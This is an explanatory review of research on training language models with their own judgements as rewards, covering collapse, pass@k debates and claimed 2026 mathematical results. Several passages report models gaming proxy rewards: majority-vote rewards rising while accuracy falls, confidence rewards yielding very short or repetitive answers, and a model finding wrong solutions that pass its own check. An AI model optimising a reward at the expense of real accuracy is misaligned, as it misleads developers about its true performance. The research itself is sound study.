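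Qi and colleagues gave each judge 50 correct and 50 incorrect solutions. The 4-billion-parameter model accepted 26 of the correct ones and 21 of the incorrect ones, only slightly better than guessing. After one round of training, it accepted 31 correct and 9 incorrect solutions. The 1-billion-parameter model accepted 16 correct and 15 incorrect solutions before training, and only 18 and 11 after. A model that rejects most of its correct solutions has few good examples to learn from.

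Revision can also make correct solutions wrong. In 100 attempts by the 4-billion-parameter model, one round of revision fixed 27 wrong solutions and broke 12 correct ones. The smallest model fixed and broke nearly equal numbers.

Size alone doesn't determine how much a model improves using its own judgement. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose only from 17.3% to 19.4% with either method, but reached 30.6% with true labels. It got about 16% of the gain that true labels gave, a far lower share than the smaller Gemma model got.

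Even where training worked, it mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. Over three rounds, the 4-billion-parameter model's pass@1 rose from 31.0% to 44.1%, while its pass@32 rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%. Researchers disagree about whether other kinds of training do more than this.

The gains on ordinary mathematics were small. Qi and colleagues trained the same model on 20,000 questions from OpenThoughts3, a collection that includes proofs and other problems without easily checked answers. Its score rose from 75.8% to 77.4% on MATH-500 and from 84.5% to 87.4% on word problems with tables, but fell from 89.2% to 89.0% on GSM8K. Doubling the number of training examples brought little further improvement and lowered some scores.

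Qi and colleagues suspect that the model can't reliably judge open-ended solutions. However, in a separate test it judged MATH solutions correctly 81% to 89% of the time, compared with 53% to 60% for the puzzles. Much of that difference may arise because most of its MATH solutions are correct. The model also had less room to improve in mathematics, so poor judgement may not be the only reason for the small gains.

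### Progress slows as the gap closes

When a model trains on the answers it prefers, its ordinary answers become more like its selected ones, so selecting has less effect. Song and colleagues found that the generation-verification gap on GSM8K fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, for models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. Pass@k rose for small k but fell for large k, perhaps because the models rejected rare correct answers. Some of the first round's improvement came from fine-tuning the models to use the required answer format, not from their judgement.

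Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe this slowdown with two equations. Let U_s be the model's uncertainty about its ordinary answers and U_v its uncertainty about the ones it selects. Lower values count as better. Both fall at a rate that depends on the gap between them:

dU_s/dt = −α × E, dU_v/dt = −β × E

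where E grows with U_s − U_v, and α is larger than β because ordinary answers improve faster. In the simplest case, E is proportional to the gap. The gap then shrinks exponentially, and both quantities approach the same limit:

U_∞ = ( α × U_v(0) − β × U_s(0) ) / (α − β)

If U_s starts at 1.0, U_v starts at 0.6, and α is twice β, the limit is 2 × 0.6 − 1.0 = 0.2. If U_v starts at 0.8 instead, the limit is 0.6. A model can therefore improve further if its selected answers are much better at the start.

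Sun and colleagues found that these curves fit the training of several models. But the equations assume that both quantities keep improving, so they can describe a plateau but not a decline. Falling uncertainty is also a poor sign of progress if the model is becoming more confident in wrong answers.

### Rewards that rise while accuracy falls

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with the majority reward and once with true labels. At first, the majority reward worked as well as true labels or better on three sets of competition problems. Later, the majority reward kept rising while accuracy fell. They varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of samples and the penalty for moving away from the original model. Performance eventually declined under nearly all the settings, and even the most stable run collapsed after about 1,000 steps,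 or four passes through the data.

They also compared five rewards that use only the model's own outputs, and found that these failed in different ways:

- Majority voting and self-certainty declined slowly.
- Rewarding the probability of the whole response produced very short responses. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a total probability of 0.35, while twenty have only 0.12.
- Two rewards that averaged confidence over all the tokens produced repetition. Once a phrase has appeared several times, the model can predict the next copy with near certainty, which raises the average.

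To see what happens on individual problems, He and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model on each of 25 problems. In 22 cases, the model became more confident in its original answer, whether right or wrong. Two wrong answers became right, and one right answer became wrong.

The starting model largely determined how long training lasted. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout, but it had first learned from a much stronger model's answers, so its stability was partly due to distillation.

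He and colleagues suggest using the time to collapse, measured as the number of steps until fewer than 1% of the rewards are correct, as a quick test of a model. Among seven models, those that lasted longer generally gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with true labels. The test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than that training. They say the test needs no true labels, but they count a reward as correct only if it matches the true reward, which requires knowing the answers.

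### Small sets of problems are safer

With 32 or 128 problems, training stayed stable for 600 steps. With 512 or more, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. When He and colleagues repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems, using three random seeds, the smallest set never led to collapse and the set of 512 always did. Training on 32 problems also shifted the model's probabilities only about half as far from their original values as training on 512. The researchers think the model memorised answers to the few problems it saw without changing how it approached others.

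Training on the 40 problems from one competition test, without their answers, also avoided collapse and raised accuracy on that test and another. This makes the method more useful for adapting a model to a small set of questions than for general training.

In a more extreme experiment, the researchers chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. Training made the model more confident in those wrong answers, but its accuracy on two competition tests improved.

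### How wrong votes can still help

Learning on some problems can change a model's answers to others. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) reports that TTRL raised the majority accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%. Majority accuracy could not have risen if training had only made each problem's majority answer more common. However, coin-toss rewards also greatly improved this model on this test, so the size of the gain is weak evidence about the effect of voting.

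Wilson and colleagues explain this by looking at a whole batch of problems. Each problem pushes the model's weights in some direction, and training applies the sum of these pushes. If B pushes have a typical length s and an average alignment ρ, their sum has a length given by

length² = B × s² × ( 1 + (B − 1) × ρ )

An alignment of 1 means that all the pushes point the same way, and 0 means that they are unrelated. With an alignment ρ of 0.02, 256 pushes of length 1 add up to a length of about 40. If 76 of the problems have wrong votes and the resulting errors are unrelated to one another, those errors add up to a length of only about 9.

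The researchers measured individual training updates in five models and found that errors from majority voting were about as unrelated to one another as errors from random rewards. In one batch of 256 problems, the majority answer was wrong on 76, but the combined update still made the correct answer more likely on 82% of those. Reversing 30% of the true rewards at random left the direction of the update intact, while reversing the same share according to response length ruined that direction.

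Few rewards are wrong at the start of training, even when many majority answers are. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, only 37% of majority answers were correct, but 92% of rewards were. Suppose all 16 answers to a problem are wrong and the most common one appears three times. Those three are wrongly rewarded, but the other 13 correctly get no reward, so 81% of the rewards are right. As training makes the wrong majority answer more common, more of the rewards become wrong. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps.

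A model can still lose the ability to solve some problems while its average score improves. Gupta and Joshi report that three models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, while pass@1 stayed level or rose.

Wilson and colleagues' analysis applies to single updates, and training with true labels still produced better final results. They expect voting to fail when many problems share the same mistake, or when repeated training on the same problems lets errors accumulate. The second prediction is hard to reconcile with He and colleagues' result on their smallest dataset, which the model saw 600 times without collapsing.

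### What delays the decline

A model's own judgements can remain useful as a reward for longer when its answers are easy to check. A test by He and colleagues used Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 5 and 9 and a target of 24, one solution is 3 × 5 + 9. Finding this may take several tries, but checking it takes one calculation. The model checked its own solutions, and its verdicts served as the reward.

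Rewarding solutions that passed the model's own check worked much better than rewarding confidence. The share of correct rewards dropped around step 200, as the model found wrong solutions that passed the check, but then recovered and stayed above one half while true accuracy kept rising. An instruction-trained Qwen3-1.7B improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. The base version succeeded with only one of two checking prompts. He et al. group this method with external rewards such as compilers, but unlike a compiler, this checker changes during training because it is the model being trained.

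Stopping early can also preserve gains, if the developer can tell when to stop. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, followed a system called R-Zero, in which one model writes questions and another learns to answer them. Accuracy peaked in round 4 of 15 and began a clear decline in round 9. To detect this without labels, the researchers trained a small language model on the text from each round and measured how much harder the next round's text was for it to predict:

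C_t = (average loss on round t) − (average loss on round t − 1)

In this run, C_t reached zero in round 3, one round before the peak. The method stops once C_t has stayed below a tenth of its first value for two rounds. It also gives more weight to questions and answers to which the small model assigns low probability. This measures novelty rather than correctness, so new mistakes would also count as useful information.

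Keeping answers varied offers another kind of protection. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, added a bonus for rare answers to TTRL. For a group of G answers, their analysis says that the bonus must have a weight above about

1 / log(G − 1)

to prevent collapse, or 0.37 for a group of 16. That applies if the bonus enters before GRPO divides the rewards by their spread. If it enters afterwards, the weight has to be two to three times larger. On MATH-500, the bonus kept more correct answers among the samples and raised pass@32, but lowered pass@1. Hwang and Hwang also proved that a method that treats all answers alike can't turn a wrong majority into a right one. It can only keep the right answer available for a better judge to find.

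Training can also collapse when the model doesn't judge its own work. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on programming problems with an external program that graded its code. Under REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than GRPO, accuracy rose from 25% to 81% in 50 steps and fell almost to zero by step 200. Lin then divided training into ten stages of up to 20 steps. With ordinary REINFORCE, the model finished at 11.8%. It finished at 22.2% when Lin stopped each stage soon after the point where the previous stage had peaked and continued from the best checkpoint. This method needed the external grader to find each peak. GRPO reached 20.7% without early stopping, but accuracy still fell about 17 points between the peak and the end of a typical stage.

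A developer who has only some true labels might save them for the later stage of training. In Qi and colleagues' puzzle experiments, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 48.0% when it used true labels on easy puzzles and then its own verdicts on harder ones. It reached 53.3% when it used its own verdicts on the easy puzzles and true labels on the harder ones, the same score as with true labels in both stages. These results seem to conflict with Sun and colleagues' theory, which predicts that the timing of outside help matters little.

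## Does the model gain new abilities or use old ones better?

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards mostly helps a model use abilities it already has. In some experiments, though, the model has also combined those abilities into procedures that it almost never produced before. If training only makes a model more reliable, a developer without a stronger teacher can use it to bring the model closer to the limit set by pretraining, but not to raise that limit.

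### What many attempts can reveal

A higher pass@1, such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's large gain on the AIME, could come from new abilities or from more reliable use of old ones. Researchers therefore also give the original model many attempts at each problem to see whether it could already solve it. A problem that a model solves 5% of the time adds little to its pass@1, but the model has a 96% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁴) of solving it at least once in 64 attempts.

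Suppose a base model solves half of the problems in a test 20% of the time and never solves the rest. Two kinds of training could both double its pass@1:

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 50% |
| After training that brings the solvable half to 40% | 20% | 50% |
| After training that brings the other half to 20% | 20% | 100% |

The test can mislead when answers are short. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one.

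It also can't detect very rare successes. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, its pass@1,024 is about 0.1%. If training raises its success rate to one half, the ability looks new, although the base model could already solve the problem on rare attempts. A language model usually gives every text some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually solve every problem. An ability can therefore be called new only if the base model couldn't reach it within a stated number of attempts.

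### Base models that overtook their trained versions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started the current dispute with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but as the number of attempts grew, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a test of mathematics and science, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9% with 128 attempts per problem.

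To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers read the solutions to GSM8K problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had solved 25 such problems, 24 of them with sound reasoning at least once. The trained model had also solved 25, 23 of them with sound reasoning at least once. The programming results followed the same pattern, and programs that pass a full set of unit tests are very hard to guess.

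On the 2024 AIME, the base model had solved nearly every problem that the trained model solved. In a comparison on only two problems, it also gave the trained model's answers about as much probability as the answers it tended to write itself. In another experiment, training raised accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered pass@256. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did better than its base model at both small and large k. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can add new ways of reasoning, while current reinforcement learning stays within what the base model can do.

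### Why scores with many attempts fall

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, show that this decline doesn't prove that a model has learned nothing new. If a model solves a problem with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the benefit of a small increase in p is

k × (1 − p)^(k − 1)

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the rate at which pass@k rises with p is k(1 − p)^(k−1). With k at 256, this rate is about 198 when p is 0.001, but about 4 × 10⁻¹³ when p is 1/8. In training, a model commonly makes eight attempts at each problem. If one of them succeeds, the model would almost certainly solve that problem within 256 attempts, so more training on it can't noticeably raise pass@256. GRPO learns only from problems with at least one success, so nearly all of its updates go to problems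 the model can already solve within 256 attempts. Training also makes the model concentrate on the approaches it already uses most and lose rarer ones that other problems need.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH problems for 20 epochs. Between the fifth epoch and the last, its average pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. After training, the model solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it failed a larger number that the base model had solved. Chance explains some of these changes, since a model can fail 256 times in a row on a problem it occasionally solves.

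The researchers got better evidence by training only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, which raised pass@256 above the base model's on both harder tests. Unlike in GRPO, every wrong answer got a fixed penalty, which pushed the model towards approaches it hadn't tried. A method based on this idea kept pass@256 within half a point of the base model's on three tests and raised it from 53.3% to 63.3% on the 2025 AIME. That gain is three problems out of 30, so the method mostly prevented losses. Its pass@1 on the AIME was 9.9%, below GRPO's 10.8%.

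Other recent results suggest that training removes abilities the base model had. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces this loss to problems the base model could solve only occasionally. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. Those pass@64 scores match 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, so the drop may be a single problem.

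The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model's earlier training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that when reinforcement learning followed supervised fine-tuning, pass@1 on GSM8K rose and pass@32 fell, which is the usual pattern. Both rose when the researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretraining checkpoint. One possible reason is that such a checkpoint still has a lot to learn about how to answer questions at all.

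### Longer training, more attempts and larger models

Perhaps the trained models needed more training. *ProRL* (2025) was the best-known reply to make this case. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), *ProRL* argues that prolonged reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve some problems that the base model couldn't solve even with extensive sampling.

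The ProRL recipe eventually became less effective. *BroRL* (2025) continued training a ProRL model with the original 16 attempts per problem and, separately, with 512. The table gives the model's three benchmark scores.

| Attempts per problem | Extra training, in hours | First score | Second score | Third score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 56.3 | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
| 16 | 133.8 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
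| 512 | 98.1 | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |

More attempts give the model more chances to find a rare success. But the gains in the table are around one point or less, and we can't tell from average scores whether the model solved anything it couldn't solve before.

In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tracked pass@1,024 while training a base model with a trillion parameters. It rose early and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They describe this as a discovery phase followed by a sharpening phase. The base model rarely wrote out its reasoning step by step, so part of the early rise may come from learning to reason at length. Tang and colleagues call pretraining a "rigid upper bound" because they argue that reinforcement learning can't invent concepts missing from the pretraining data. A plateau in one training run is consistent with such a bound but doesn't establish it,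 because harder training problems might have raised pass@1,024 further.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain, but its method relies on a teacher. Across five models tested on two AIMEs and MATH-500, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points, while the paper's method raised it by 9.8 points. Before each of three rounds of reinforcement learning, the method fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to just 20 problems at or beyond the limit of what the model could solve. A little teaching may therefore help a lot, but the result doesn't show that rewards alone can expand the range of problems a model can solve.

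### New procedures from old steps

Greater reliability is harder to distinguish from new ability when a problem takes many steps. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time. It succeeds 0.08% of the time (0.7²⁰) and has about a 5% chance of solving the problem at least once in 64 attempts. If training raises each step to 95%, the model succeeds 36% of the time and almost certainly solves the problem within 64 attempts. It has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve a problem that it could rarely solve before. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains new abilities under reinforcement learning this way.

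Abdulsalam and colleagues built an artificial task to test whether a model does more than this. They pretrained a small model on strings of letters and rules for replacing part of a string with a single letter. One rule might turn "ae" into "c" and another "bc" into "a", so "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". In reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce a string to a target letter and got a reward only for the final result. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time took more than the 256 tokens the model could write.

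In the two hardest groups, the base model solved none of the 32 problems in 1,024 attempts. The trained model solved problems from these groups within 16 attempts. It had learned valid shortcuts, such as turning "bae" directly into "a", which never appeared as single steps in pretraining. Training on filtered correct answers, as in reinforced self-training, improved the model faster at first, but the gains then levelled off.

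Filtering and GRPO treat bad steps differently. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in 2 of the 4 successes and 9 of the 12 failures. Filtering keeps the 2 successes that contain the shortcut and trains the model to copy every step in them, including the shortcut. GRPO makes the shortcut less likely because it appears in a larger share of the failures (75%) than of the successes (50%).

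The researchers then tested Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. They first taught it to remove one gate at a time. On four sets of 40 circuits that were too long for this method, the model rarely succeeded even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 circuits from the respective sets within 16 attempts, using a valid shortcut each time. The researchers also tested a shortcut that training had never required, and the model used it on 7 of 9 circuits.

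This is good evidence that training with rewards can produce a new procedure. But these problems were hard because of the token limit, and the starting model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted within that limit. It might have solved many of the others step by step if it had been allowed to write more.

The model also needs to have learned the component skills already. In the letter task, shortcuts became common only if pretraining had included enough replacements in a row. The same number of separate replacements wasn't enough. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) trained models on basic skills for organising data, but the training didn't transfer strongly to a structure that needed one further skill, splitting points along a chosen dimension. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes a similar "coverage wall" in earlier experiments,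 where models carried out familiar solutions more reliably but still failed on newer problems because they planned poorly.

### A few decisions the base model wouldn't make

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for where in an answer training helps. They tested Qwen3-4B-Base and a copy trained with GRPO on 120 AIME problems. In their main experiment, they used both models to generate each answer. When the two models had the same most likely next token, they sampled from the base model as usual. When the most likely tokens differed, they used the trained model's token.

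| Who writes the answer | Pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Base model, with the trained model's choices where they differ | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but this recovered 90.5% of the gain. The base model could evidently carry out most of a solution once the trained model had made certain choices for it. Those choices still numbered about 250 in an average answer of 6,217 tokens.

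Sharpening alone didn't have this effect. Zhang and colleagues sampled from the base model after raising the probability of each whole answer to the fourth power, which favours answers that were already likely. This added 2 to 4 points on MATH-500 but gave no consistent gain on the AIME. Training therefore did more than make the base model's likely answers even more likely.

The mixture also kept more variety than the trained model. With 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the problems, while the trained model solved 61.4%. The loss of coverage that Yue and colleagues found may therefore be a side effect of training that is not necessary for its benefits.

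### Tasks with several rounds of interaction

Yue and colleagues suggested that a model might go beyond its base model's abilities if it could interact with an environment over several turns. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions that need two searches, where the second depends on the result of the first. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, a model must first identify the director.

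In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained with rewards on 200 search questions. With 64 attempts at each of 100 new questions, the base model solved 77 and the trained model solved 81. The trained model solved five questions that the base model couldn't, and failed one that the base model solved. On mathematics problems, which weren't part of the training, it gained three and lost three, so a few questions can switch by chance. If each switch were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as five to one would happen about 22% of the time. The difference between training with rewards and imitation is clearer. A copy fine-tuned on expert searches for the same 200 questions solved only 73 of the new ones. The model trained with rewards solved nine that this copy couldn't, and the copy solved one that the model trained with rewards couldn't.

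*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents trained this way had a lasting lead over the base model on four interactive tasks, including programming and database queries. The lead shrank, and sometimes reversed, when the agents had only a few turns.

The researchers then compared single actions from the same situation. The trained model chose better than the base model in 46.8% of the programming situations and 42.8% of those in a simple grid game. After the researchers inserted a mistake, it chose better in 67.3% and 65.7%. It also finished 38.5% of these programming tasks, compared with 22.9% for the base model. Training had mainly taught the model to recover from errors, which it can do only if it has turns left. This helps in tasks that allow corrections, but the improvement could mislead a developer whose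 agent makes payments or deletes records, since those actions often can't be undone.

### Where the dispute stands

The February 2026 survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* calls the question unresolved and suggests that the answer depends on how close a task is to the base model's limit. The later experiments support this view. On single-answer mathematics, standard training usually makes models more reliable but often reduces their coverage somewhat. Models have gone further on tasks they can break into familiar steps, especially when they can see the results of their actions. The clearest cases come from artificial tasks or small models, and none of the experiments shows reinforcement learning teaching a model a fact or concept it lacked.

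*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 patterns of internal activity that had no measurable link to reasoning early in reinforcement learning but a clear link by the end. These might be new abilities, or new combinations of features the model already had.

### Surpassing every human supervisor

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is the clearest case of a system that gained new abilities without a teacher. It learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone, without human games. Its network started with random weights, so it had no pretrained skill to draw on.

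For each position, AlphaZero's network gave every move a probability and estimated who would win. A search used these estimates to look ahead. Suppose the network favoured move A, but the search found a strong reply to it and spent 700 of its 800 trials on move B. Training would then move the network's probability for B towards 700/800, or 0.875. The network also learned to predict the final result of each game, which the rules determined. The improved network made the next search better, and the cycle repeated. AlphaZero later beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time.

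Self-play also keeps a model from failing every time. AlphaZero played against itself, so every game with a winner gave it a success to learn from, and its opponent improved at the same rate. A language model that fails every attempt at a theorem has no comparable success to learn from.

In 2026, language models surpassed the best human results on some problems in mathematics. One was 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions with up to three variables each. With n variables, there are 2ⁿ combinations to try. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the time needed must grow exponentially with n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes this hypothesis with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October, writing 14 million tokens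 with no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation, and the result has a formal version in the proof checker Lean.

Nobody had this answer, so no supervisor could have shown it to the model. An internal OpenAI model found a similar result independently. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to trying every combination unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, so its importance is theoretical. Szeider also checked that the statement OpenAI verified in Lean expresses the intended result, though with a slightly weaker bound. People still need to check this, because a proof checker guarantees only that a proof establishes the statement it was given.

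Anthropic has described how another unreleased Claude model found a new bound while working on the Riemann hypothesis. The model first tried 650 ideas, and none worked. A staff member who isn't a mathematician then told it to try again. It spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. The two sessions produced 31 million tokens. Some of the model's success may therefore come from how much searching and checking it did, and not only from its training.

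These accounts explain how Anthropic ran the models but give little detail about how it trained them. The statement accompanying the 3-SAT algorithm omits the training data, the rewards, whether training included proof checking, and the number of failed runs. By contrast, DeepSeek and the developers of Ring-Zero published their training methods in detail, but they tested their models on problems with known answers.

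The 3-SAT result shows that a model can surpass its human supervisors where a sound checker exists. It doesn't show whether the decisive ability came from pretraining, reinforcement learning, distillation from specialised models or the long search. To separate these, Anthropic could give the model from before reinforcement learning the same problem and the same budget of 14 million tokens. Anthropic would have to repeat the test many times, because a single failure would reveal little about what that version could do.
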